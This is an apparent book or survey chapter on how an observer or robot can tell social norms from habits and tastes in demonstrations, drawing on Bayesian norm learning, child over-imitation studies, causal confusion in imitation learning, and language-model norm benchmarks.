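| Two couriers at once, in three pairings | 20 | Concern for a colleague from the courier's own reward | Norms of courtesy to everyone |

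Twenty deliveries from each of the other couriers are enough to show whether they avoid the grass, but too few to measure a lean like +0.69, because the standard error would be about 0.5. If the lean matters to the firm, the extra deliveries should come from the first row, where 100 trips at well-chosen stakes already give more precision than the robot is likely to need.

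## Telling norms from shared habits

Comparing different jobs reveals errors in a single task reward, and comparing different couriers reveals private tastes, but neither comparison shows why every courier does the same thing on every job. The shared behaviour may be a norm, a habit they all picked up from one trainer, a skill such as holding a tray from underneath, or an effect of the layout, such as a gate that swings open towards the left path. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs evidence that would differ depending on which one is true. The share of people who follow the pattern usually doesn't help distinguish them.

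### Five couriers who keep left

Suppose the firm watches five other couriers make one delivery each, and all five take the left path. If couriers have a norm of keeping left, the firm might expect 90% of them to comply. If each courier has only a personal habit, left and right should be about equally common. The percentages in this example are illustrative.

chance of five lefts under a norm = 0.9⁵ = 0.59

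chance of five lefts under personal habits = 0.5⁵ = 0.031

The ratio of the two chances, the *likelihood ratio*, is about 19. Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's prior odds by this ratio. An observer who started with odds of 4 to 1 against a norm ends with odds of about 4.7 to 1 in favour, a probability of 83%.

That comparison leaves out shared habit as an explanation. If one supervisor who always kept left had trained all five couriers, they would keep left at the same 90% rate as under a norm. The likelihood ratio between a norm and a shared habit would then be 1, so an observer who had thought a shared habit twice as likely as a norm would still think so after watching them.

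| Explanation | Weight beforehand | Chance of five lefts | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 1 | 0.59 | 31% |
| Personal habits | 4 | 0.031 | 7% |
| Shared habit | 2 | 0.59 | 62% |

The probability of a norm has risen from 14% to 31%, not to 83%. If the firm watched 500 couriers and 90% of them kept left, it could rule out personal habits as the explanation, but the probability of a norm would still be only one in three.

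### Inferring rules from what a group does

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that does this kind of updating for many candidate norms at once. In their simulated world, agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes more polluted. A newcomer has a list of 68 candidate norms and watches three experienced agents for 300 steps. The candidates include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

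The newcomer assumes that everyone pursues their own reward and that everyone shares the same norms. It updates each candidate separately:

new probability of a norm ∝ old probability × chance of the observed actions if that norm held

The softmax rule gives the chance of each action, with a penalty for breaking the norm included in the reward. Seeing an agent pass up apples on someone else's land therefore raises the probability of a prohibition, while seeing an agent take them lowers it without ruling the prohibition out. With the courier's numbers, each delivery by the left path multiplies the odds of a norm over personal habits by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each delivery by the right path by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so one breach cancels nearly three cases of compliance.

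When the experienced agents followed five norms, the learner had accepted 83% of them after 300 steps, meaning it gave each a probability of at least 95%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare this with the millions of steps that earlier trial-and-error methods needed. But only 32% of the norms the learner accepted were real, or roughly four in a list of thirteen. As it watched for longer, it found more of the real norms, but the share of accepted norms that were real fell from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end.

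Some of the false norms prohibited things that nobody had been in a position to do. For instance, the learner concluded that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, but the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Other false norms arose because the learner scored each candidate norm separately. Five couriers who keep left support "keep left at this gate", "keep left at every gate" and "keep left on weekdays" equally, so a learner that never compares the candidates can accept all three.

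The learner also made the opposite mistake. A farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The learner tended to take these failures as evidence that no such rule existed, so its belief in the obligation averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that better learners should recognise unintentional failure. The recorded behaviour probably already contains the evidence for this, since a farmer who chases the cleaner without catching him behaves quite differently from one who walks off with the apples.

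The learner cannot tell a norm from a shared habit, because "everyone does this out of habit" is not among its hypotheses. The experiment did not test this ability, since every pattern that the experienced agents were built to share was a norm. In another experiment, three learners started with no norms and tried out rules that they thought might hold. They came to agree on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Each agent complies because it thinks the others share the rule, but none ever objects to a breach, so by the definition used here they have something closer to a shared habit. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan deliberately left out sanctions, and note that sanctions would give evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to obey it.

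### What a reproach adds

Breaking a norm draws disapproval, but departing from a shared habit mostly doesn't. To tell which one explains why couriers keep left, the observer should look at what happens when somebody doesn't. Suppose couriers take the right path on ten deliveries, and a resident or another courier tells them off on three. People let many breaches pass, so the observer might expect reproaches after 30% of departures if keeping left is a norm, and stray complaints after 2% if it is a habit.

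likelihood ratio = (0.3³ × 0.7⁷) ÷ (0.02³ × 0.98⁷) ≈ 320

The three remarks raise the odds of a norm over a shared habit from 1:2 to 160:1, a shift that observing 500 compliant couriers could not produce. The table breaks the evidence down by delivery.

| What the observer sees | Norm against personal habits | Norm against a shared habit |
|---|---|---|
| A courier keeps left | 1.8 to 1 for the norm | No evidence |
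| A courier goes right and nobody objects | 7 to 1 against | 1.4 to 1 against |
| A courier goes right and somebody objects | 3 to 1 for | 15 to 1 for |

As the last row shows, a learner that records only compliance and violation misses the evidence in punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner counts every breach as evidence against the norm, even though a breach that somebody punishes is evidence for it.

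The ratio of 320 depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of harmless departures from habit draw a remark. If the estate has a resident who complains about everything and the rate is 10%, the same three reproaches give a ratio of only 4.6. The observer should estimate this rate from how often people complain about departures from habits that are plainly not norms. Who complains also matters, since three reproaches from one resident may show only that resident's taste.

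Silence after a breach is harder to interpret. If ten breaches draw no reproach, the likelihood ratio is 29 to 1 against a norm that people enforce 30% of the time, but only 1.4 to 1 against one that they enforce 5% of the time. Neighbours who dislike confrontation may mind a great deal and say nothing. Norms that people rarely break also provide less of this evidence, because observing ten breaches takes about 100 deliveries at 90% compliance and about 1,000 at 99%.

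Some researchers build sanctions into the definition of a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls choosing one action over another normative when a widely shared convention encourages the first or discourages the second. It separates these conventions from the narrower ones of small groups whose members know each other well. A reproach from a courier's workmates may reflect only the narrower kind, and a robot that works for the whole estate would need to distinguish the two. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) adds that a sanction informs everyone who sees it or hears about it, as well as the person it targets. An observer can therefore learn from a reproach to somebody else.

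However, a reproach alone doesn't show which behaviour prompted it. The courier who hears "Excuse me!" on the right path may also be whistling, wearing muddy boots and ten minutes late. To find out which of these the resident minds, the observer has to compare breaches that have some of the features but not others.

### Other signs, and how they mislead

Reproaches are rare, so the observer will want other evidence as well.

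| Evidence | Why it suggests a norm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reproach or avoidance | Other people mind the breach | The person may be enforcing a work routine, warning of a danger or objecting to something else |
| Apology | The courier expects others to mind | People also apologise for accidents and delays |
| Compliance that drops when nobody is watching | Other people's opinion is part of the reason | The courier may behave differently alone for another reason, such as being less hurried |
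| Persistence at a cost | Something holds the behaviour in place | Strong habits also persist, and many norms excuse people when the cost is high |
| Teaching newcomers | People want the behaviour to continue | They teach skills and safety too, and pass on useless steps along with them |
| Explicit statement | Someone says that there is a rule | Official rules may be dead letters, and people make up reasons for their habits |

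A drop in compliance when nobody is watching is stronger evidence for a norm than steady compliance is for a habit. Suppose half of the people who follow a norm comply less when they are alone, and 5% of those who follow a habit change their behaviour for unrelated reasons. A drop in compliance is then 10 to 1 evidence for a norm, while steady compliance is only about 2 to 1 evidence for a habit, because people who accept a norm often follow it in private.

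Persistence is even weaker evidence of a norm. If the left path becomes three minutes longer and the couriers keep using it, they may still be acting out of habit, as long as the gate and the rest of the setting are familiar. If they stop, they may have been following a norm but decided that nobody could reasonably expect a three-minute detour. How they stop is more informative, because a courier who had only a habit takes the shorter path without comment, while one who thinks she is breaking a rule may look round first or explain herself to a resident she meets.

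If an observer can talk to the couriers, asking them is often the easiest way to get evidence. "What would happen if you went right?" is a better question than "Why do you go left?" People can answer the "why" question with any plausible reason, but an answer about what would happen describes other people's reactions, which the observer can check.

### Why people copy useless steps

Human learners have the same difficulty when they watch someone handle an unfamiliar object and must decide which steps matter. Psychologists study this by adding visibly useless steps to a demonstration, and they call copying those steps *over-imitation*.

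The best-known experiment, by Horner and Whiten, used a puzzle box with a reward inside. Chimpanzees who could see how the box worked went straight for the reward, while three- and four-year-old children copied the useless steps along with the useful ones, as recounted in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014).

Adults also copy useless steps, even when they do not know that they are in an experiment. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor slid a bolt off the top of the box, poked a stick into the hole underneath, which led nowhere, and then took the reward out through the front. Of 100 people who saw this, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Of 121 who had not seen it, 18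 did something similar. Adults copied as much as children. The study counted only visitors who got the reward out, so it does not cover those who tried and gave up.

Researchers disagree about why people copy useless steps, and their explanations match the parts of the courier's residual. On the *causal confusion* account, a child copies a useless step because she falsely believes it helps to open the box, like a courier who thinks the left path is shorter. On the *normative* account, she copies it because she thinks it is part of the proper way to open the box. On the *affiliative* account, she copies it to be like the person who showed her, a motive closer to concern for a particular colleague than to a norm.

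Marsh and colleagues tested the first account with 94 children aged five to eight, who watched an adult do simple things with familiar objects. For example, the adult got a toy duck out of a box by unclipping the lid, tapping it twice and taking it off. The researchers told the children to get the duck out as quickly as they could, and many still tapped the lid. Afterwards the children rated each action on a scale from sensible to silly, and they had copied the actions they rated silly more often than those they rated sensible. Causal confusion can hardly explain that. The ratings came after the copying, so some children may have noticed only later that the tapping did nothing, but seven-year-olds already know how a lid works.

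The most direct evidence for the normative account comes from studies, cited by Marsh and colleagues, in which children explain the useless step in terms of what one ought to do and protest when somebody else leaves it out. A protest is a sanction, so by the test used for the couriers these children have learned a norm, or think they have. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) reviews experiments in which three- to six-year-olds copied more useless steps when an adult described the procedure as a convention rather than as a way to get a result.

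Other findings fit the affiliative account. Rizvanović and colleagues describe an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds saw one person open a box efficiently and another inefficiently. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method when the person who had shown it was present, and tended to use the efficient one when left alone. They may only have wanted to please that adult, although an observer might take their behaviour for a norm that lapses when nobody is watching.

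But the zoo visitors copied a stranger who, as far as they knew, had no interest in what they did. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested an explanation that covers both results, which is that people first copy quickly without asking why, and social motives matter only once they stop to think. The 89 children in the study, who were about five years old, first saw one adult tear up another's picture while a third comforted the victim. Then either the wrongdoer or the helper fetched a marble from a transparent box, using four useless steps that included clapping and pushing a lever that did nothing. The researchers told each child to get a marble however they liked and left the room. Children copied the wrongdoer as much as the helper.

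Next, the other adult fetched a marble directly. Both groups of children then performed the useless steps less often. Only those who had seen the helper take the long way and the wrongdoer the short one still performed them more often than children who had seen no demonstration. The demonstrator's identity affected copying only after the children knew of an alternative.

Over-imitation is also less general than the box experiments suggest. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, report that about 60% of studies had used Horner and Whiten's box design. They instead had children bend a pipe cleaner into a hook and lift a small bucket out of a jar. When an adult first looped string round the jar to no purpose, a third of the French and Serbian children copied the loop. The normative account predicts less copying when a step wastes time or has bad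 consequences, and Frick and colleagues cite studies that found this.

No single account explains all the results. The normative account explains the protests, which the others don't explain well, and fast copying best explains the zoo and the first half of the marble experiment. So a new courier who keeps left in her first week may just be copying the person who trained her. The observer learns more from which path she takes once she knows that the right-hand one is just as quick.

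A shared habit could also arise without a single supervisor. Suppose workmen close the right-hand path for a month, one courier goes left, and each newcomer copies the courier before. After some years everyone goes left and nobody remembers the closure. Watching five of these couriers is then more like watching one courier five times than making five independent observations. If newcomers also conclude that left is the proper way and start correcting each other, the habit has become a norm, even though the right-hand path has been open for years.

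### Rules without a direct use

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) explains why it is a mistake for an engineer to drop a rule such as keeping left just because it achieves nothing. The paper calls a rule *important* if following it directly benefits somebody else, as with speed limits, and *silly* if it does not, as with many dress codes, but people can care deeply about silly rules too.

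Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their example from ethnographers who lived with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that inferred the goal of arrow-making might sensibly leave out the smoked feathers. But one man makes his arrows 2.3 metres long, well over the usual length, and uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the mockery as better evidence of a norm than the uselessness of the practice, since a useless practice might be only a habit.

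Their explanation is that such rules give people information about their group. People benefit from belonging to a group only if its members will enforce the important rules, and nobody can be sure of that without seeing them do it. Important rules are rarely broken, so silly rules give people more chances to see whether others react. A resident who hears one courier tell another to keep left has some reason to think that the first would also speak up if the second opened a customer's parcel.

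Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. Some are punishers, who act against any breach they witness, and the rest never do. When an interaction involves an important rule, the agent the rule protects gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so agents can expect to gain from belonging to the group only if more than half of its members are punishers. When it involves a silly rule, no one gains or loses anything, but the agents still see whether the bystander is a punisher. Agents who expect a loss from staying leave permanently.

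Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers and an agent has to estimate this share from what it sees. After ten important cases, the standard error of its estimate is 0.15, too large to tell 60% from the break-even point of 50%. If nine out of ten rules are silly, it will have seen 100 cases in the same time, which reduces the standard error to 0.05. In the simulations, the true share of punishers was 60% and the agents were uncertain about it. When nine out of ten interactions concerned silly rules, about 75% of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Among groups with fewer silly rules, those that survived first lost most of their members. When the true share was 40%, so leaving was the right decision, groups with many silly rules broke up much faster.

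These benefits disappear if silly rules are too burdensome or if the members already know each other well. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff in every interaction to show that they will act. When this amount was 0.02 and the agents were already confident about the share of punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. The model also assumes that an agent who enforces silly rules will enforce important ones. An observer of a real group would need to check this, since someone who is strict about dress codes may do nothing about theft. The simulations show that silly rules can be useful, but they don't show that the Awá smoke feathers for this reason. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applied the idea to groups of reinforcement learning agents.

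Uselessness is therefore a poor reason for a robot in the garden to classify a behaviour as habit. If the robot takes the right-hand path and nobody can sensibly reproach a machine, people on the estate lose a chance to see rules enforced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars on a motorway, would weaken a group in this way, but leave the question open.

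They also argue that a machine should know which of its norms are silly. Silly rules vary from place to place for no particular reason, so a robot that has learned to keep left on one estate should not expect the same rule on the next, whereas a rule against opening parcels probably holds on both. When following every rule becomes too burdensome, the robot should drop the silly ones first. The courier's behaviour on ordinary days may not show which rules are silly, because she may avoid breaking both kinds equally often.

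### Language models as newcomers

NormGym, the simulated community with 50 arbitrary rules, tests whether a machine can infer norms by itself. Li and colleagues place a language model in the community for 200 steps, during which it sees what the other members do and a red cross on anyone who breaks the hidden rule. At least one other member always breaks it. The model must then complete new errands without breaking the rule. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was inferring the rule rather than following it. People reached 88%, though this figure takes the best performance for each rule.

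The models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw somebody else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they watched others go unsanctioned. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may come within six squares of a member of another group. It then saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without drawing a red cross, but gave up the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Even if the community had punished only 30% of such moves, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be less than one in 10²⁶. Seeing others comply is not enough to tell a norm from a shared habit, but seeing violations go unpunished can show that a supposed norm doesn't exist. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or along with their own mistakes.

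Li and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one needed in the courier example. They took the eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that nobody enforced. The model never mistook this shared habit for the rule, and it still scored 100% on six of the eight. This is encouraging, although the model was most likely to pass on rules it already handled perfectly.

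Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found the opposite in a different setting. A small language model joins two others to discuss exam questions. The two established members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol. Otherwise they reply "No response." A second language model helps the newcomer by working out the norm and editing its messages. When the established members also had quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those along with the norm, and the setups that followed the norm best also copied the quirks most. In one case the norm was to include one symbol, but the helper's written rule required that symbol, another symbol and two irrelevant words.

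Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and chose long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them used up much of the limit. Children copy fewer useless steps when copying leaves them worse off, but the language models kept copying, ran out of words, and did worse on both the questions and the norm. With the strongest helper, Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half.

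In NormGym, the red cross marks one agent at one step, so the newcomer can see which move caused it, whereas in the discussions a refusal follows a whole message and could concern anything in it. The discussions also have only two established members, so a quirk of one appears in half of what the newcomer reads, and the newcomer never sees either of them sanctioned for breaking the norm. Newcomers copied somewhat less in setups that compared accepted messages with refused ones, but still too much. Wynn and colleagues suggest that a learner should ask whether a message would still have been refused if one particular feature had been different. A newcomer can test this by leaving out one feature at a time. If it leaves out the sonnet and the others still answer, the sonnet is not a norm.

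## Wrong attributions and the tests that expose them

An observer who guesses how to sort the courier's residual can keep a habit as if people required it, or drop a norm as if it mattered to no one. The same weight can lead to either mistake, and the usual accuracy measures often miss both.

### One weight, two mistakes

If the observer keeps the whole residual, the robot still goes left after the landscaper's bend, because +0.69 outweighs 0.5. If the preference for left began with an old closure, the robot loses 20 minutes a day on a round of 40. No fault shows up in its logs, because it is earning as much reward as it can.

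An engineer who notices the delay might delete every residual weight smaller than 1. In the garden this removes the lean and keeps the lawn penalty of 3.10, which may be right. The firm then applies the same rule to a robot that carries linen in a hospital. The porters there also keep left about twice as often as right, so their lean has a weight of about 0.69 too, and the engineer deletes it even though they keep left to leave room for stretchers.

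A strict norm can be given a small weight if it applies only some of the time. Suppose a porter feels a penalty of 5 for being on the right when a stretcher is coming, and otherwise has no preference. If a stretcher is due on one trip in three, the porter goes left on 99% of those trips and on half of the others, which is 66% overall. An observer whose features don't include stretchers will fit a single weight of 0.68, because the fit includes the many trips on which the rule didn't apply.

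Judging weights by their standard errors would be better than judging them by size. After 100 trips, the standard error of the porters' lean is about 0.21, so chance is a poor explanation for its value of 0.69. But the courier's lean passes the same check and may still be a habit.

### Clones that take an effect for a cause

Learning algorithms make similar mistakes on their own. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a standard example. An engineer trains a model to imitate a driver from pictures that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later, so the light predicts the next action very well. The model learns to brake only when the light is on, and it drives badly on the road. A model trained on the same pictures with the dashboard masked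 drives well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard ahead as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the light.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. They trained one clone with the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input and one without it. Both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The clone with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the other's performance, or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the held-out actions better than the other clone but played worse.

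They also cite another group's experiment with cars in a realistic video game, where the extra input was the car's own past path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts vary a lot between runs, but the car without its past path did better on all three driving measures, even though its prediction error was higher.

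De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that treats every input as a possible cause, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network with random inputs blanked out to let it act on any set, and then search for the right set by experiment. In one version, they run the candidate policies and favour the sets that earn the most task reward. In the other, they ask the expert what to do in the states where the candidates disagree most. Running the policies nearly closed the performance gap on the hopping robot after some tens of runs, but asking the expert didn't help on the video games. The method needs inputs that each describe one thing, and the researchers tested it with a misleading input they had planted themselves.

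The choice between these versions matters to someone looking for norms. A clone of the courier that can't tell grass from paving will cross the lawn more often and deliver faster, so a search guided by task reward would class "this is grass" as a distraction and remove the norm. Asking the courier what she would do at the edge of the lawn avoids this problem.

### Clones that repeat themselves

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many such failures to clones that learn to repeat the previous action. If a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green, such a clone predicts every step of the record correctly except one, but it never pulls away when it drives.

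The consent rule that Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz used has the same weakness. The carer's behaviour changes only when a signal reverses the patient's last wish, which happens on one step in ten. A clone that repeats its last action would match 90% of the demonstrator's steps and ignore every withdrawal of consent.

To test whether clones do this, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine, and compared experts with their clones on six simulated robots. The clones saw only joint positions, so they needed two successive frames to work out speeds, but two frames also reveal the last action. On all six robots the clone was easier to predict than the expert. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. One walking clone fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement,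 and some running clones never set off, though the experts had neither habit.

The remedy trains a second network, called an adversary, to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features, while the clone is trained to prevent this. Drivers who are braking often keep braking, so erasing everything about the previous action would also erase useful information about the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the next action as an input, which trains the clone to erase only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. A further penalty discourages the clone from using more information than it needs.

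| Simulated robot | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Two frames and the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The figures are average rewards per run. The remedy helped in all of these tests, though the humanoid stayed far behind its expert. On the hopper, the version with only the adversary predicted held-out actions about ten times worse than the ordinary clone but earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant gain when the robot worked from images.

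*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* describes two other remedies from research on driving: hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples, and penalising the clone for retaining information about past actions. All these remedies rely on the past being mostly a distraction, but many norms depend on what happened earlier.

### What has followed since 2025

Newer clones often use *diffusion policies*, which start from random actions and refine them in steps. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the predictability test on them in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. Clones of the older kind still repeated themselves more than the experts did, but the diffusion policies had the opposite fault, with each action depending on the previous one 10 to 100 times less than in the experts' behaviour. The proposed remedy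 also reverses the earlier one, because the policy has to predict its own past actions along with its future ones. They report that this tripled the success rate of policies with long histories.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that a long history did less harm than others had claimed, and little harm with enough data and a suitable network. They attribute part of Torne's gain to a separate choice, freezing the network that processes the images. They say that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies, so the older results may not carry over.

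In one task, which resembles returning something borrowed, a robot pushes a block to the centre of a table and then has to push it back to where it started. Policies with a short history could push the block back to one of the possible starting places, but their input didn't show which one was right. Removing the history to prevent copying would make a norm about returning things impossible to follow.

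Robots that take instructions in words have a related weakness. If each task always appears with its own background or camera angle in the demonstrations, the robot can learn to recognise the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses another adversarial method, which often eliminated this shortcut in tests. In one comparison in *CofactVLA* (2026), a robot model that succeeded on the standard background failed completely on a checkered one. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised average success on a benchmark of visual changes to 69.1%, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative.

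Learning a reward instead of a policy doesn't remove the problem. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), rewards learned from people's comparisons of robot behaviour were causally confused in three tasks, even with many comparisons.

### How a norm turns into noise or an average

A norm can be lost even if nobody prunes it. Suppose an observer assumes that the courier cares only about time and fits only her temperature. Because the lawn is the fastest route, the model predicts that she crosses it on at least a third of her deliveries at any positive temperature, but she crosses it on only a tenth. The best fit is an infinite temperature, at which she picks routes at random. The observer concludes that she is careless and sends out a robot that plans better than she does, and it crosses the lawn every time. The observer could have caught the mistake by comparing the 33%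 that the fitted model predicts for the lawn with the 10% in the record.

Methods meant to outperform the demonstrator can make a worse error. Suppose a learner ranks the courier's deliveries by speed and extrapolates from the slow ones to the fast ones. The few deliveries in which she crossed a lawn then rank highest, and the learner treats her usual compliance with the norm as a mistake.

Pooling data from different people can also dilute a norm. Suppose the residents of one estate mind footprints, giving a lawn penalty of 3.10, and those of another don't mind at all. Couriers choosing between the lawn and the right path cross the lawn on 25% of deliveries at the first estate and 88% at the second. With equal numbers of deliveries from each, the pooled share is 57% and the fitted penalty is 1.74. That is less than the two minutes saved, so a robot with the pooled reward crosses every lawn,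 including those where people object.

Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, argues that when calm and aggressive drivers share the road, ordinary IRL collapses their styles into an arbitrary average. Koev splits the reward into the driver's own progress and the effect on neighbouring cars, and the designer chooses how the learned policy should treat the neighbours. This makes the social part easy to inspect, but the designer has to know the norm already. Averaging did occur in the motorway experiment by Chang and colleagues, where methods that pooled drivers with different favourite lanes drifted towards the middle. However, lane preferences are tastes, and averaging them does less harm than averaging norms.

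Some norms disappear when demonstrations from different groups are pooled. One rule in NormGym requires the orange group to leave by the left door, the green group by the bottom door and the blue group by the right door. An observer who ignores the groups and sees equal numbers from each finds a third of the people leaving by each door, and so detects no rule.

### Seven tests, in order

The firm should start with the test that needs only a computer, so that nobody spends time in a garden testing a reward that fails it. The comparison of rewards comes late because it needs rewards fitted to several jobs and couriers.

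| Test | In the courier's case | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | Train a new robot on R plus the recovered residual | A reward that works only beside the policy it was learned with, or that counts R twice |
| Change the task | Swap parcels for breakfast trays, with a new R | Something missing from the reward for one job |
| Change the stakes | Make the shortcut save 6 minutes instead of 2 | A wrong temperature, or a courier who sometimes goes left without thinking |
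| Remove the cue | Move the garden gate | A habit tied to that gate |
| Hold out demonstrators | Fit the reward to three couriers and predict a fourth | A private taste |
| Compare rewards | Measure the distance between rewards from different jobs or couriers | An arbitrary choice among rewards that fit equally well |
| Show people cases | Ask residents about trips on which the candidates disagree | A shared habit, or a norm that nobody demonstrated |

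The new robot in the retraining test has to start from random behaviour, because one that starts as a clone of the courier already avoids the grass, whatever its reward. Glazer and colleagues used this test to find that a reward learned on one task had guided only the agent trained alongside it. Retraining can also show that a reward counts speed twice, because the new robot then crosses the lawn far more often than the courier does.

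When the task changes, the observer should compare the robot with a person doing the new task, not with the recordings of the old one. If the courier stops leaning left when she carries trays but the robot still leans, she was leaning because of the parcels. This test won't detect a habit that she brings to every job.

Raising the stakes tests the assumed temperature. It also exposes a courier who sometimes goes left without thinking, because she will do so however much time the shortcut saves. It does not expose a habit that works like a default policy. If a courier refuses the shortcut even when it saves 20 minutes, the residual is probably closer to a ban than to a price, and the observer should change the residual's form.

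Moving the gate gives a quick answer about the lawn but a slow one about the left path. If she favours the left path out of habit, her odds of taking it should fall from 2-to-1 to even. Telling those odds apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 90 choices between the two paths. A firm that moves the gate for a week and sees no clear change has learned little about why she favours the left path.

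A reward full of the courier's tastes and habits will predict her own held-out deliveries well, because those deliveries contain the same tastes and habits, just as the held-out driving data contained the brake light. The test therefore needs another courier's deliveries. Suppose the fourth courier uses the left and right paths equally. Over 50 of her choices between them, a model with the lean typically assigns her record a probability about 19 times lower than a model without it does.

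Comparing rewards step by step can exaggerate the difference between them. Penalty A, for stepping onto the lawn, and penalty B, for stepping off it, differ by 3 at two separate steps, but they give every delivery to the door the same total. A plain correlation can instead hide a difference that matters. Adding −1 to every minute leaves a reward's correlation with the original at exactly 1, but the robot then crosses the lawn. A safer measure is to list the trips the robot will actually make and count the pairs that two rewards rank in opposite orders. For the three routes to the door, A and B agree on every pair. If the list also includes leaving the parcel on a table on the lawn, 1.5 minutes from the gate, they disagree on two of the six pairs.

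Those two pairs are the cases to show people. A resident could watch one recording of a robot leaving a parcel on the table and another of a robot walking round to the door, and say whether either bothers them. Residents should also see a robot use the right path when the left one is free. If nobody minds, keeping left is a habit, however many couriers do it. Rewards learned from many comparisons were still confused, so each pair of recordings should differ in only one respect. If a robot crosses the lawn and is also running late, a resident who objects could be objecting to either.

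### Scoring the goal and the norm separately

All these tests need separate scores for the norm and the goal. In NormGym, a newcomer gains 10 points for each completed goal and loses 0.1 for each step and 20 for each breach. A newcomer that reaches both goals in 20 steps but breaks the rule once scores −2. One that obeys the rule but reaches only one goal before time runs out at 100 steps scores 0. The totals are nearly equal, but the first newcomer needs to learn the norm and the second needs to learn the task.

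*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for separating norms from task goals. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road or fetching a ball in a friend's house. Each scene must show the evidence for the norm, let the planner reach the goal with or without breaking the norm, require different actions for compliance than for violation, and allow a program to score the goal and the norm separately. Every scene also has a stored solution that satisfies both. The norm score covers the whole sequence of actions, so a planner that walks across the road outside the crossing fails it even if it reaches its goal.

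The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are earlier versions of the models in the NormGym results. The instruction named only the goal. Across the three models, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In almost half of all trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

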